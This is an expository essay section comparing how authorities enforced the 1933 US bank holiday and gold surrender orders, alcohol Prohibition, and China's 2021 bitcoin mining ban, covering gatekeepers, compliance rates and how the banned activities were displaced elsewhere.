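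One possible replacement was scrip, paper that a local body issues to serve as money when official money is scarce. In the panic of 1907, clearing houses had issued certificates backed by their members' assets, and banks used these mainly to settle debts with each other. The New York clearing house had scrip printed again in March 1933. But the proclamation allowed such certificates only with the Treasury's permission, and the new Treasury secretary, William Woodin, announced that there would be no scrip. Instead, the Reserve Banks would issue a new kind of official note that did not need gold backing. The government printed the first notes within 24 hours of ordering them. They removed much of the demand for scrip, without the government having to track down its issuers.

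The Treasury also relaxed the halt. From 6 March its officials drafted regulations to keep food moving and allow other essential business. A complete stop to banking could hardly have lasted more than a few days, because employers would have run out of cash for wages. The holiday was enforceable partly because it was short and the government could decide what to exempt.

### Why the money came back

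The banks reopened in stages that followed the structure of the clearing system. Licensed banks in the twelve Reserve Bank cities opened on 13 March, those in about 250 other cities with recognised clearing houses on 14 March, and the remaining licensed banks on 15 March. On the evening of 12 March, Roosevelt told the country by radio that only sound banks would be allowed to reopen.

Officials could not be sure of that. On the night of 7 March Awalt had telegraphed the chief bank examiner in each of the twelve districts for a sorted list of national banks, and an assistant marked the results on a map with coloured pins. When Roosevelt read him a draft of the speech, Awalt began to say that in the rush there might be some exceptions, but the president cut him off. Because of this uncertainty, the Treasury insisted that each Reserve Bank approve the member banks in its district, reasoning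 that the Reserve Bank would then have to supply them with whatever cash they needed. The governor of the San Francisco Reserve Bank resisted for eight hours on the telephone before approving the Bank of America, which had more than $600 million in deposits.

Depositors began returning their money almost at once, and by the end of March the public had brought back $1.18 billion, two-thirds of the currency it had withdrawn since early February. Silber attributes this to the Emergency Banking Act of 9 March, which he argues amounted to a complete guarantee of deposits in the reopened banks. The Act let the Reserve Banks issue the new notes against a wide range of a bank's assets, and on 11 March Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover any losses this caused them. Newspapers reported that the government had guaranteed deposits morally, if not officially. On 15 March, the first trading day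 after the holiday, the Dow Jones index of share prices rose 15.34% from its previous close.

Wigmore argues instead that a shortage of gold explains why New York's banks closed when they did. In early 1933 anyone could still exchange dollars for gold at $20.67 an ounce, and many people expected Roosevelt to devalue the dollar. Wigmore found daily records showing that the New York Reserve Bank's gold fell from $965 million on 1 February to $381 million on 4 March. The bank could still have issued $9 billion in paper currency, but it was running out of gold. The Chicago Reserve Bank refused to buy $100 million of New York's government securities, and the Board did not force the other Reserve Banks to lend to New York until 7 March. Wigmore attributes the calm after the closures mainly to the ban on gold withdrawals, the controls on foreign exchange, and the devaluation that began in April.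 He also argues that formal deposit insurance cannot have reassured large depositors, since it started only in 1934 and covered no more than $2,500 per depositor.

Temin and Wigmore went further in a 1990 article. They attributed the economic recovery to the devaluation and gave the bank holiday almost no credit, arguing that markets were quiet in the first month. Silber objects that they overlooked the jump in share prices on 15 March, and that the guarantee he describes had no upper limit, unlike the later deposit insurance.

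Silber's account fits the dates better on the hoarded cash, most of which was back in the banks weeks before the dollar began to fall on 18 April. The dates do not rule out the other part of Wigmore's argument, because banks had been forbidden to pay out gold since 6 March. The two accounts may largely concern different people, with small depositors wanting to know that their bank would pay and large holders wanting to get out of dollars. On either account, closing the banks was not enough by itself. Michigan's governor had closed his state's banks but could not guarantee their deposits or stop an outflow of gold, and the run had spread.

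Some of the money that came back in March was itself gold, however, and its owners had a further reason to return it.

### The demand for gold

Americans held gold as coin, bars, and gold certificates, which were banknotes that the Treasury had promised to redeem in gold. During the bank holiday, the Federal Reserve Board began to ask banks who had withdrawn it. In a circular of 18 March, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (1933) asked for the name and address of everyone who had withdrawn gold coin or certificates since 1 February and not redeposited them by 27 March. The circular amended requests sent on 9 and 13 March. No order yet required people to surrender gold they already owned. But anyone who kept withdrawn gold past the deadline could expect to be put on a list, and had to consider that the government might publish the list or use it to prosecute.

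On 5 April, Roosevelt (1933) issued *Executive Order 6102*, which required every person and company in the continental United States to deliver their gold coin, bullion and certificates to a Reserve Bank or a member bank by 1 May. They received the same face value in other money, and the Treasury paid reasonable transport costs. Each person could keep up to $100 in coin and certificates (slightly less than five ounces of gold) and rare coins of special value to collectors. The order also exempted reasonable amounts for industry and the arts, gold held for foreign governments and central banks, and gold that the Treasury had licensed for other purposes. Anyone who acquired gold later had three days to hand it in.

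The government later tightened the policy twice. On 28 August Roosevelt gave owners until 18 September to register the gold they still had. On 28 December the Treasury secretary ordered people to surrender all gold coin except rare coins and a few other minor categories, and he later set 17 January 1934 as the deadline.

Friedman and Schwartz reproduce Federal Reserve estimates of the gold coin that remained outside the Treasury and the Reserve Banks during these months.

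| Date | Gold coin outside | Measures by then |
|---|---|---|
| End of February 1933 | $571 million | None |
| End of March 1933 | $367 million | Banks forbidden to pay out gold; Reserve Banks asking for names |
| End of April 1933 | $335 million | Order to surrender gold by 1 May |
| End of December 1933 | $311 million | Registration; second order to surrender |
| End of January 1934 | $287 million | Final deadline passed |

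Over the eleven months, $284 million in gold coin came in, just under half of what had been in circulation. Almost three-quarters of this arrived in March, before the order to surrender gold was issued. The order, which threatened ten years in prison, brought in only $32 million in April. The later figures are harder to interpret because, under the $100 exemption, about three million people could in principle have legally held all the remaining coin until the end of the year. Another $24 million came in after the Treasury withdrew the exemption.

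The public probably returned a smaller share of its gold than these totals suggest, because the February estimate includes coin in the vaults of commercial banks, and member banks had to deliver their coin to the Reserve Banks.

### The coin that never came back

The Federal Reserve dropped the last $287 million in gold coin from its monthly statement of money in circulation. Its statisticians assumed that most of it had been lost, destroyed, exported without a record or put into collections, and that people still held an unknown part of it illegally.

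Friedman and Schwartz tested this assumption. National bank notes, another kind of money, had disappeared at a rate of about $1 in every $1,000 a year. They applied that rate to the average amount of gold coin in circulation from 1907 to 1933 and got losses of $12.7 million, which is probably too high because coin is harder to lose or destroy than paper. They estimated unrecorded exports at no more than about $80 million, using figures for the money that immigrants sent home and travellers spent abroad. Less than $12 million came back to the Treasury between 1934 and 1960. These three amounts explain a little over a third of the missing $287 million, which leaves more than $180 million. Friedman and Schwartz did not estimate how much was in legal collections, but they concluded that private owners had illegally kept most of the missing coin.

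People gave up gold certificates much more readily. Holdings by the public and the banks fell by nearly three-quarters, from $649 million at the end of February 1933 to $178 million at the end of January 1934. A certificate was only a promise by the Treasury, and it lost its special value once the Treasury stopped honouring it. A jeweller or a foreign bank would still value a gold coin for its metal.

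This difference helps explain some very optimistic reports from the time. In the autumn of 1933, Time's *JUDICIARY* column reported that known hoarders had turned in $38.9 million in gold since April, after visits from Justice Department agents, and that people the government had not identified had turned in more than $300 million. Since the amount of coin outside fell by only $56 million between the end of March and the end of December, most of that money, apart from any bars, must have been paper certificates.

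### Five thousand names

The lists from the banks made some owners easy to find. According to files described in the National Archives' *Classification 81*, the director of the Bureau of Investigation, which later became the FBI, sent each of 21 field offices the names of possible hoarders that the local Reserve Bank had supplied, and agents went to see them. A Utah newspaper reported in *TURNED IN GOLD* that about 5,000 people were on the list when the campaign began, and that nearly 300 were still refusing to give up their gold.

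More than nine in ten of the people the government could name appear to have complied. But the government had no list of people who had received gold coins as wages ten years earlier or had withdrawn them in January. By late August the attorney general had finished investigating the known hoarders and was proposing ways to recover hundreds of millions of dollars in unlisted gold, according to the Manawatu Times' *Secret Hoards of Gold* (1933). Time put the number of people still defying the orders at about 30,000, six times the number on the original list, but did not explain how anyone had counted them.

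Prosecutors did very little even about the hoarders they knew of. The first indictment came on 27 September, almost five months after the deadline for surrendering gold. Time reported that when police in Clarendon, Virginia, arrested 15 people and found $2,000 in gold on them, the Justice Department declined to prosecute for hoarding. In 1935 the department told the Bureau to stop investigating gold hoarding and refer any further correspondence to the Secret Service. Some of this restraint was probably caution, since officials wanted the courts to uphold the orders before they brought more cases. But agents were also limited in what they could do without hoarders' names, short of searching people's homes.

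### Gold in the vault and gold at home

The first person indicted, a New York lawyer named Frederick Campbell, had exchanged gold certificates for 27 bars and paid Chase National Bank to store them. Each bar carried a Treasury stamp and a number. In September 1933 he asked for them back, and the bank replied that it would have to surrender them to the government. Campbell sued the bank on 26 September and was indicted the next day for failing to register the gold. He said he did not care if he went to jail in defence of his constitutional rights, according to the Hawera Star's *CHARGE OF HOARDING* (1933).

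However determined Campbell was, the government didn't have to find the bars or persuade him, because Chase had them and would not release them. In Kraakman's terms, Chase was a reliable gatekeeper. Refusing Campbell would at most lose it a customer and his storage fees, while handing over the bars could have exposed its officers to the same penalties he faced. Like every other member bank, it also depended on the Reserve Bank for cash and clearing.

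Someone who kept gold in a drawer or under a floorboard needed no licence to keep it and did not depend on anyone for supplies. A bank without access to cash would have been in trouble within a week, but gold can lie in a box for decades. To get it, the government had to rely on the owner's honesty or fear, or know where to search.

Gold owners also had a stronger motive to disobey than the banks did, because the closure protected the banks while the gold order cost owners money. Control alone therefore doesn't explain why the two orders had different results. Those who complied received $20.67 an ounce. In January 1934 the government fixed the price at $35, so anyone who had kept an ounce and could sell it abroad stood to gain almost 70%. The price for late surrender stayed at $20.67, which may be why owners turned in so little of the missing coin.

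## Prohibition of alcohol in the United States, 1920–1933

From January 1920 to December 1933, the US Constitution banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks. The government closed most of the legal industry at once. Americans drank far less at first, but drinking recovered because illegal producers did not need the old breweries, distilleries or saloons. As with the gold order of 1933, officials had to deal with people scattered across the country. Unlike gold owners, who could only hide what they already had, anyone with sugar, yeast and a simple still could make more spirits.

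Although Prohibition began with emergency measures, it was a long moral ban rather than a short emergency order. Its supporters meant it to be permanent, it took effect with a year's notice, and many of the people it covered saw nothing wrong with drinking.

### From saving grain to banning drink

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, 26 states already had prohibition laws. That August Congress passed a food control law that stopped distillers from using grain and other foodstuffs to make spirits for drinking. It also let the president limit the production of beer and wine. The Wartime Prohibition Act followed on 21 November 1918, ten days after the armistice. It banned brewing and winemaking after 1 May 1919 and all sales of liquor after 30 June, until the army had demobilised.

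The states ratified the permanent ban, the Eighteenth Amendment, in January 1919, and it took effect a year later. The National Prohibition Act, usually called the Volstead Act, limited legal drinks to less than 0.5% alcohol, far below the strength of ordinary beer. It did not punish people for buying a drink, and it let them keep lawfully acquired liquor at home for themselves and their guests.

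### The industry the government could close

The fullest official account of what happened next is the *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) by the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement, better known as the Wickersham Commission after its chairman, George Wickersham. The commission found a great deal wrong with Prohibition but credited it with abolishing the saloon.

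The legal trade was easy to close because the government already supervised it. Since 1862 every brewery and distillery had operated under a federal licence and kept detailed records for inspectors. Saloons needed passing customers, so they stood on street corners and at factory gates, where police could easily find them. Distillers could stay in business by making industrial alcohol or medicinal whisky, but brewers had only "cereal beverage", beer with nearly all the alcohol taken out. The federal government gave up the tax on alcohol, which had long supplied more than a quarter of its revenue.

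Closing the breweries removed a large part of the country's alcohol. In 1910–1914, Americans drank 20.38 gallons of beer and 1.46 gallons of spirits per person each year. Spirits contain six to seven times as much alcohol as beer, so beer supplied about two-thirds of the alcohol from these two sources. Beer is also bulky and therefore expensive to hide, which gave sellers a good reason to switch to whisky and gin. The price of beer rose by more than 700%, but that of spirits by only 270%, according to figures collected by the economist Irving Fisher and cited by the Cato Institute, an American think tank that opposes such bans.

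### Industrial alcohol and illegal stills

Industrial alcohol came closest of the new sources to having a chokepoint. By 1930 fewer than thirty companies, with about fifty plants, held permits to produce it. But makers of dyes, fuels and many other goods needed it, and Congress had promised them an ample supply in the Volstead Act itself. The government could not shut the plants without shutting those industries too.

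The government relied on denaturing, which means adding substances that make alcohol unfit to drink. A skilled chemist could recover the alcohol from almost any mixture. Some industries needed milder additives, which were easier to remove, so buyers of that alcohol had to have a permit. Most of the diversion involved this alcohol, because inspectors could not follow every shipment past its first buyer without closely controlling ordinary businesses.

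Diversion peaked around 1926. Officials then tightened the permits and, from 1928, set a yearly quota for each plant. The director of prohibition estimated that 9 million proof gallons (gallons of liquid that is half alcohol) were still diverted in the year to June 1930, and a statistician put the figure at 15 million. Per head, even the higher estimate is less than a tenth of the spirits Americans drank before the war. The controls probably helped reduce diversion, but according to the Wickersham Commission, it also fell because illegal distillers had become so efficient that bootleggers had less use for industrial alcohol.

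A distiller needed something to ferment, some equipment and a place to work. Corn sugar became a favourite ingredient because it left no smell or ash to give the still away. Production of corn sugar rose sixfold between 1919 and 1929, and most of it appears to have gone into illegal whisky. It had some lawful uses, and the Volstead Act did not cover it because it contained no alcohol. Its producers also came to have a strong interest in keeping enforcement lax.

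Federal agents seized 2,375 stills in 1913 and six times as many in 1929. With the states' seizures, the 1929 total was more than twelve times the 1913 federal figure. The commission thought the increase reflected more distilling as much as stricter policing, since the number of stills in operation did not seem to fall. A large still soon paid for itself, so its owners treated seizures as a running cost. They paid their workers' fines, supported the families of those in prison and rehired the workers on release.

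### Beer, wine and the home

Legal breweries were also hard to police. They made cereal beverage by brewing real beer, storing it and removing the alcohol when they had an order. An employee could run a hose from the storage tank into the barrels and ship the beer with its alcohol still in it. The government did not have enough inspectors to keep one in every plant. If it revoked a dishonest brewer's permit, inspectors could no longer enter without a warrant, and they could seldom get the evidence for one from outside.

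Smaller brewers worked in cellars, often with wort, the sugary liquid that yeast turns into beer. Factories could legally make wort and sell it ready to ferment because, like corn sugar, it contained no alcohol. One state's tax records on wort and malt syrup showed that nearly all of the taxed product went into beer.

Households could make wine even more easily. The Volstead Act allowed people to make "non-intoxicating" fruit juices at home, and some courts held that the 0.5% limit did not apply to these juices, so a jury had to decide in each case whether the drink was intoxicating. Grape growers and makers of wine kits sold their products openly. To stop home production, officials would have had to restrict grapes, sugar and yeast or search millions of homes. The commission acknowledged that officials had virtually given up trying to stop it.

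### Prescriptions and smuggling

Medicinal liquor required a doctor's signature on a government form. A patient could have no more than a pint of spirits in ten days, and a doctor could write no more than a hundred prescriptions in ninety days. Some druggists bought books of forms that doctors had already signed, but most doctors followed the rules, and the Wickersham Commission treated prescriptions as a minor source of illegal liquor. It recommended dropping the numerical limits because it thought doctors' resentment of them hurt enforcement more than the limits helped it. Prescription was the only one of these routes with a dependable gatekeeper, because doctors held licences and had other ways to earn a living.

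Smugglers needed a foreign supplier and a place to bring the liquor in, and they could choose from nearly 19,000 miles of coast, lakes, rivers and land border. When General Lincoln Andrews took charge of federal enforcement in 1925, he found 280 men patrolling the land borders with Canada and Mexico. A smuggling ring could profit if one boatload in five got through. Better coordination between federal services cut smuggling at Detroit, but shipments elsewhere on the same stretch of river rose by more than Detroit's fell.

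The US government had no authority over Canadian distilleries. In July 1930 Canada helped by refusing to clear liquor for export to the United States, but by then smugglers had other routes. In the five years to 1929, Canada's declared whisky exports to the British West Indies had more than doubled. Its exports to Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, small French islands off Newfoundland, had almost quadrupled, to more than the islanders could have drunk. The commission doubted that the Canadian measure had worked.

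### Too few agents, and states that stood aside

The federal government began with 943 prohibition agents in July 1920 and had roughly 1,500 ten years later, about one for every 80,000 Americans. Inspectors, investigators and other enforcement staff brought the total to 2,836. The Coast Guard and the customs service also helped, but the services did not work together easily.

Agents were poorly paid, and on average about 40% of enforcement posts changed hands each year. In 1927, 59% of the staff who took a qualifying examination failed it. By mid-1930 the service had made 17,972 appointments and dismissed 1,604 people for bribery, theft and other misconduct, counting only the cases that somebody had discovered and could prove.

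Officials disagreed on how many agents would be enough. The director of prohibition asked for 500 more, partly because he could not train a larger number in time. One local administrator wanted 200 for a single city, and a state police chief thought his state alone needed 1,000. The Wickersham Commission settled on an increase of 60%, with twice as many special agents and investigators. If the local officials' estimates were right, that increase would have been far too small to cover the country.

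The amendment's drafters had expected state and local police to do much of the enforcement. New York repealed its prohibition law in 1923, Montana in 1926, Wisconsin in 1929 and Massachusetts in 1930, while Maryland never passed one. The federal ban still applied in these states, but federal agents could not police every bar. Some other states kept their laws without enforcing them. In St. Louis in 1926, prosecutors brought 670 liquor cases, but the courts carried out only 30 sentences and jailed four people.

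Federal courts could not make up for the gap in enforcement. Prosecutors in crowded districts cleared their backlog by offering light penalties in return for guilty pleas. Nationwide, 41.4% of federal liquor convictions led to imprisonment, but in three congested urban districts only 3.9% to 6.3% did. In 1929 Congress raised the maximum penalty to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, but this could not have deterred many people in those districts.

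Virginia's experience suggests that states' willingness to enforce Prohibition would not have been enough either. The state had its own enforcement department, worked closely with federal agents and convicted many people. Yet arrests for drunkenness in Richmond rose by more than a third in five years, and witnesses told the commission that the amount of liquor in circulation was growing.

The commission put most of the blame on public opinion. It argued that narcotics were easier to hide than liquor and just as profitable, but that officials could enforce the drug laws because almost everyone supported them. Many people broke the drug laws too, which weakens the comparison. Drug offenders made up about a fifth of the long-term prisoners in the five main federal prisons. Public support still matters, because it makes neighbours more likely to report offences and juries more likely to convict.

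The commissioners concluded that there was "yet no adequate observance or enforcement". Some wanted to try the ban for longer with more resources, while others thought the decade had already proved it unenforceable. All 11 wrote separate statements, but the report as a whole opposed repeal, and the White House stressed this in the summary it released on 19 January 1931. The next day Hoover (1931) praised the report as temperate and judicial.

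### How much did people drink?

Bootleggers paid no liquor tax and reported no sales, so there is no direct record of how much Americans drank. Miron and Zwiebel (1991) produced the best-known estimate in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, using deaths from cirrhosis of the liver, deaths from alcoholism, admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. They estimated how each of these varied with drinking in years with reliable sales figures, then used those relationships to infer consumption under Prohibition.

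They found that consumption fell at the start of Prohibition to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose within several years to about 60–70%. Consumption hardly changed right after repeal and took roughly another decade to return to its old level. The Wickersham Commission had seen a similar pattern in less systematic evidence. Most signs of heavy drinking were still below their pre-war level in 1929, but had been increasing since the first years of the ban.

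Each of these indicators has weaknesses. Arrests depend on how strict the police are, and a bad batch of liquor can raise the number of deaths even if people drink no more than before. Cirrhosis usually takes years of heavy drinking to develop, so deaths from it may lag behind changes in consumption.

Estimates of Prohibition's effect depend even more on the starting year. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) reports that the annual death rate from cirrhosis averaged 7.3 per 100,000 under Prohibition, against 11.5 in the other years from 1900 to 1997. The rate began to fall in 1908, fell faster from about 1916, and had almost reached its low point by 1919, before the constitutional ban took effect. Earlier researchers had compared years such as 1915 and 1925 and credited the ban with a fall of almost half. Using state data, Dills and Miron estimated that the constitutional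 ban reduced cirrhosis deaths by only 10–20%.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the 1991 estimates, which compare drinking before and during Prohibition without isolating the effect of the ban. Dills and Miron think the wartime restrictions may explain part of the earlier fall in cirrhosis, though they think other causes also mattered. If the restrictions did contribute, then emergency measures caused some of the decline usually attributed to the amendment.

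*The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) is more sceptical than either of these joint papers, concluding that the ban had only a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. One explanation Miron offered was that prices did not rise much, because bootleggers could evade taxes and regulations cheaply. Fisher's prices suggest a larger rise. The Wickersham Commission's evidence lies in between, since it found good whisky almost everywhere at prices that people of means could afford, and cheap, sometimes poisonous liquor for everybody else.

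Other research points to larger benefits. Dills and Miron found that state prohibition laws had very little effect on cirrhosis before 1920. But Law and Marks, in *Did Early Twentieth‐Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?* (2020), measured more precisely when each state began enforcement and which counties were already dry, and found that the laws significantly reduced deaths. They counted deaths from poor decisions as well as from alcohol-related disease, so the two results are not directly comparable. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka concluded that repeal probably harmed public health overall, mainly because infant deaths increased. A study summarised in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The longevity of dry laws* (2025) found that people born in places affected by Prohibition lived about two months (0.17 years) longer in old age.

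The evidence suggests that Prohibition reduced drinking for years, especially at the start. The size of the reduction is uncertain, but it was probably smaller than a simple comparison with the years before the war implies.

### Less drinking or none

Prohibition failed badly at ending drinking but did better as a public health measure. The Volstead Act aimed to prevent people from drinking alcohol at all, which the Wickersham Commission took to mean that the liquor in circulation should be "a relatively negligible amount". The harm from alcohol depends largely on how much people drink, so if drinking falls by a third, a good part of the harm stops too, even if many people still drink illegally.

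A partial ban reduces some dangers much less than it reduces the activity that causes them. If 1,000 people each have an independent 1% chance of causing the same disaster, it is almost certain to happen. If a ban stops 350 of them, roughly what Prohibition achieved in its later years, the chance that at least one of the remaining 650 causes the disaster is still above 99%. If it stops 700, as in Prohibition's best period, the chance is 95%. The authorities would have to stop 990 to bring it below 10%. A ban as incomplete as Prohibition can be worth having against a harm that grows with each drink, but it gives very little protection against one that a single operator can cause.

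A short emergency order gives people less time to find ways around it, and Prohibition's early years suggest this matters. The commission found that violations stayed fairly small until soon after 1921, because bootleggers lacked experience and did not yet know how strict enforcement would be. But the ban also came with a year's notice and applied to an industry the government already licensed. Even in that first period, Americans were probably drinking about three-tenths as much as before.

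## China's ban on bitcoin mining since 2021

Nobody could directly measure how much Americans drank under Prohibition. Bitcoin mining is easier to track, because anyone can estimate from public records how much is happening worldwide. In May and June 2021, Chinese authorities closed mines in one province after another, and worldwide mining fell by about half. It recovered within six months, mostly through growth in other countries. But mining in China never fully stopped, and in 2026 the country still has about an eighth of the worldwide total.

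Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central issuer. Computers around the world keep a shared record of payments, and about every ten minutes one of them adds a new batch, called a block, and collects newly created bitcoins as a reward. Miners compete to add each block by guessing, with machines that repeat a short calculation on different inputs until one gets a result that meets a set target. Most of these machines use chips that can do nothing else. The number of guesses per second is called the hashrate, and for the whole network it is usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses. The difficulty of the target is public, so anyone can calculate the miners' combined hashrate from how often new blocks appear, but not where the miners are.

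Mining machines work independently, so they don't need fast links to each other, unlike the chips in most AI training. An owner can put ten in a shed or ten thousand in a warehouse, as long as there is electricity and an ordinary internet connection.

### Province by province

Miners came to China for its cheap electricity and nearby machine manufacturers, and some local governments offered them tax breaks. An earlier attempt to shrink the industry had little lasting effect. According to *The Looming Threat of China* (2018), the central bank told local regulators in early 2018 to end miners' preferential treatment, and regulators soon had orders to scale mining down through rules on power, land, tax and the environment.

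The halt began in May 2021, when a committee of China's cabinet announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading. Provincial and local authorities carried it out, starting with Inner Mongolia, Qinghai and Yunnan. In June, officials in Sichuan, a centre of hydropower, said they had found 26 suspected mining projects and would close those they confirmed, according to China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021). The exact dates of most closures are not public.

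The detailed national rules came later, on 24 September, when the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, published a notice it had issued with ten other bodies. The notice banned new mines immediately and required existing ones to close within a time limit. It was meant to make the closures permanent. It did not cause the sudden drop in world hashrate, which by then had been recovering for almost three months.

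### Electricity as the control point

Mining machines can't run without electricity, so officials didn't have to find each machine if they could control the supply. The September notice barred power companies from supplying miners through the public grid or a private line. China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021) notes that the notice singled out small hydropower companies, which could sell power to a mine next door. Mines awaiting closure had to pay a surcharge of at least 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Sichuan set the surcharge at 2 yuan, which roughly quadrupled the ordinary commercial price.

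Beijing also gave local officials a reason to cooperate. It would count the ban on new mines when assessing their record on saving energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

Enforcement concentrated on large users and on institutions the state could easily command. In November 2021 the planning agency said it would focus on industrial-scale mining and state-owned organisations, Forkast reported. The authorities also promised to check whether schools and hospitals were mining with subsidised power, according to *Despite ban, Bitcoin mining continues in China* (Morris, 2022). Shanghai's economy and information commission (2022) told data-centre operators to search their own sites and sign a pledge not to mine. Operators who broke the pledge could face higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record.

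Officials could also detect some mining over the internet. Peking University (2021) told its departments that higher authorities had reported mining on some of its computers. Most of these computers were infected with malware. Monitoring that finds a few infected computers on a campus can presumably also find careless miners, though not necessarily those who disguise their traffic.

Courts added a financial risk by refusing to enforce mining contracts. After one such case, a Beijing court told the planning agency in Sichuan about the mines involved, and they were promptly demolished.

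Mining stops at once when the power fails. Iran's hashrate fell from about 9 to 2 EH/s after American and Israeli strikes disrupted the country's electricity supply in February 2026, according to the data service Hashrate Index's quarterly estimate, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026). It was still near 2 EH/s in the third quarter. In China, by contrast, the power stations kept running, and their owners were only ordered not to sell electricity to miners.

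### How far mining fell

World hashrate fell to a low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By 21 December it was back at 193.64 EH/s, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248.11 EH/s.

Single-day estimates of hash rate exaggerate the swings, because miners find blocks at random and an unlucky day looks like a loss of machines. *SoK* (2022), a survey of decentralisation in digital currencies, reports a 65% drop in one month, from 197 to 68 EH/s. Ju, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments*, measured a 51% fall between mid-May and the start of July.

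The size of the fall also gives a rough check on China's share of world hashrate before the ban. Ju and colleagues put that share at about 75%, while the head of an American mining company put it at "50-plus percent". The world total fell by 51%, so if China's share was 75%, roughly a third of its hashrate must still have been running at the low point, either in China or in a new location. If the share was nearer half, almost all of China's hashrate had stopped.

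Estimates for individual countries depend on mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their guesses and share the rewards. Several large pools gave the Cambridge researchers data on where their members connected from. Miners can hide their location by sending traffic through a server in another country. The researchers suspect that this is why Germany and Ireland together appeared to have 5% of world hashrate, although they knew of no significant mining in either country.

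By this method, China's share was zero in July and August 2021, 22.29% (30.47 EH/s) in September, and 21.11% in January 2022. The Cambridge researchers doubted that anyone could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. They thought it more likely that many miners had never stopped. These miners would have hidden behind foreign servers at the height of the crackdown, then switched to Chinese servers, which are faster and so slightly more profitable, once they felt safe enough.

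The Cambridge totals support this explanation. They imply that the world's hashrate grew by only about 16 EH/s between August and September, a little over half of what China appeared to gain. The other 14 EH/s or so must have come from other countries' totals. Some machines could have moved back to China that month, but it seems much more likely that their owners changed servers.

The zero was therefore partly an artefact, but the halt was real. World hashrate, which does not depend on reported locations, fell by about half. Nobody knows how much mining continued in China during July and August.

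### Machines that went abroad

Closing mines in one country makes mining more profitable everywhere else. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) explains that the network pays out the same number of bitcoins however many machines compete for them. When Chinese machines stopped, the remaining miners each received a larger share, which gave the owners of idle machines a reason to restart them elsewhere. Unless a ban lowers the price of bitcoin, total hashrate should eventually return to its old level. Fred Thiel, then chief executive of the American company Marathon Digital, told The Information in June 2021 that the crackdown was "good for us" because miners had only 900 bitcoins to share each day.

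*The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) reports that trucks loaded with mining machines crossed from China into Kazakhstan, where even small mining companies got many calls from owners looking for space. By August 2021, Kazakhstan had 18.1% of world hashrate. American hashrate grew from 26.18 EH/s in June 2021 to 42.74 EH/s in August and 70.97 EH/s in January 2022. By then the United States had 37.84% of the world total.

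Not all of this growth came from miners leaving China. Marathon alone planned to add 100,000 machines within a year, many of them new. The ban accelerated a move that had already begun. Miller reported in *The Bitcoin Mining Backlash; Dogecoin's Unhappy Inventor* that American hashrate had risen by two-thirds in the first half of 2021, and that Cambridge data showed miners leaving China before the orders of May and June.

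The new host countries were not always reliable. Kazakhstan had repeated power cuts at the end of 2021, then raised taxes on miners and began to pursue unregistered ones. FintecDaily's *从中国矿场到全球棋盘* (2026), a Chinese account of the miners' five years abroad, reports that agreed electricity prices in Kazakhstan changed overnight. In Ethiopia, miners at one point received only about 23% of their power and could not get their machines out. Some operators have since turned their sites into AI data centres.

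How quickly an industry can move may depend on how specialised its equipment is. Ju and colleagues compared bitcoin with Ethereum, another currency, which people then mined mostly with graphics processors (GPUs). The ban made bitcoin mining more concentrated among a few operators for over six months, but hardly changed the distribution of Ethereum mining. The researchers attribute the difference to GPUs, which miners can resell, use for other work or rent from a cloud provider. However, China had hosted about three-quarters of bitcoin mining and only a quarter of Ethereum's, so the ban was a larger shock to bitcoin. They tried to adjust for this, but comparing two currencies cannot separate the effect of the hardware from that of the larger shock.

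Ju and colleagues also studied a ban by a private company. On 2 November 2022 the German hosting firm Hetzner cut off servers that ran Solana, a currency whose operators put up deposits instead of running mining machines. Operators with almost a fifth of those deposits went offline that day. They estimated that the network's decentralisation recovered in about 49 days. The shock was smaller than China's ban, and operators could move just by renting a server elsewhere.

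Chinese officials had given energy use, carbon emissions and financial stability as reasons for the ban. Displacement was acceptable for some of these aims, since a machine moved to Texas, for example, no longer used Chinese electricity. But emissions affect the climate wherever they occur, and the Cambridge researchers cited a study suggesting that the ban had made bitcoin's environmental footprint worse.

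### Mining that stayed in China

Some bitcoin mining continued inside China despite the ban. The Cambridge researchers concluded that covert miners mainly used small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity, so the authorities had no large building to notice or grid customer to disconnect.

Tracking this mining has become harder. The Cambridge map's latest data were still from January 2022 when Ibañez and colleagues used it in 2024. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) gives more recent estimates, which combine pool data with sales of machines and the software they run. The table uses Cambridge figures up to January 2022 and Hashrate Index figures after that. Because the methods differ, the measured fall in China's share between January 2022 and late 2025 may not be exact.

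| Period | World hashrate (EH/s) | Attributed to China (EH/s) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | about 121 | 0 | 0% |
| September 2021 | about 137 | 30 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | about 188 | about 40 | 21.1% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | about 1,030 | 145 | 14.1% |
| First quarter 2026 | 1,066 | 125 | 11.7% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 1,004 | 120 | 12.0% |
| Third quarter 2026 | 940 | 115 | 12.2% |

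The 145 EH/s of late 2025 was about three-quarters of global hashrate before the ban. Machines had become much more efficient, so electricity use did not grow in proportion. CryptoQuant, another data company, put China's share higher, at 15–20% (LexisNexis, 2025).

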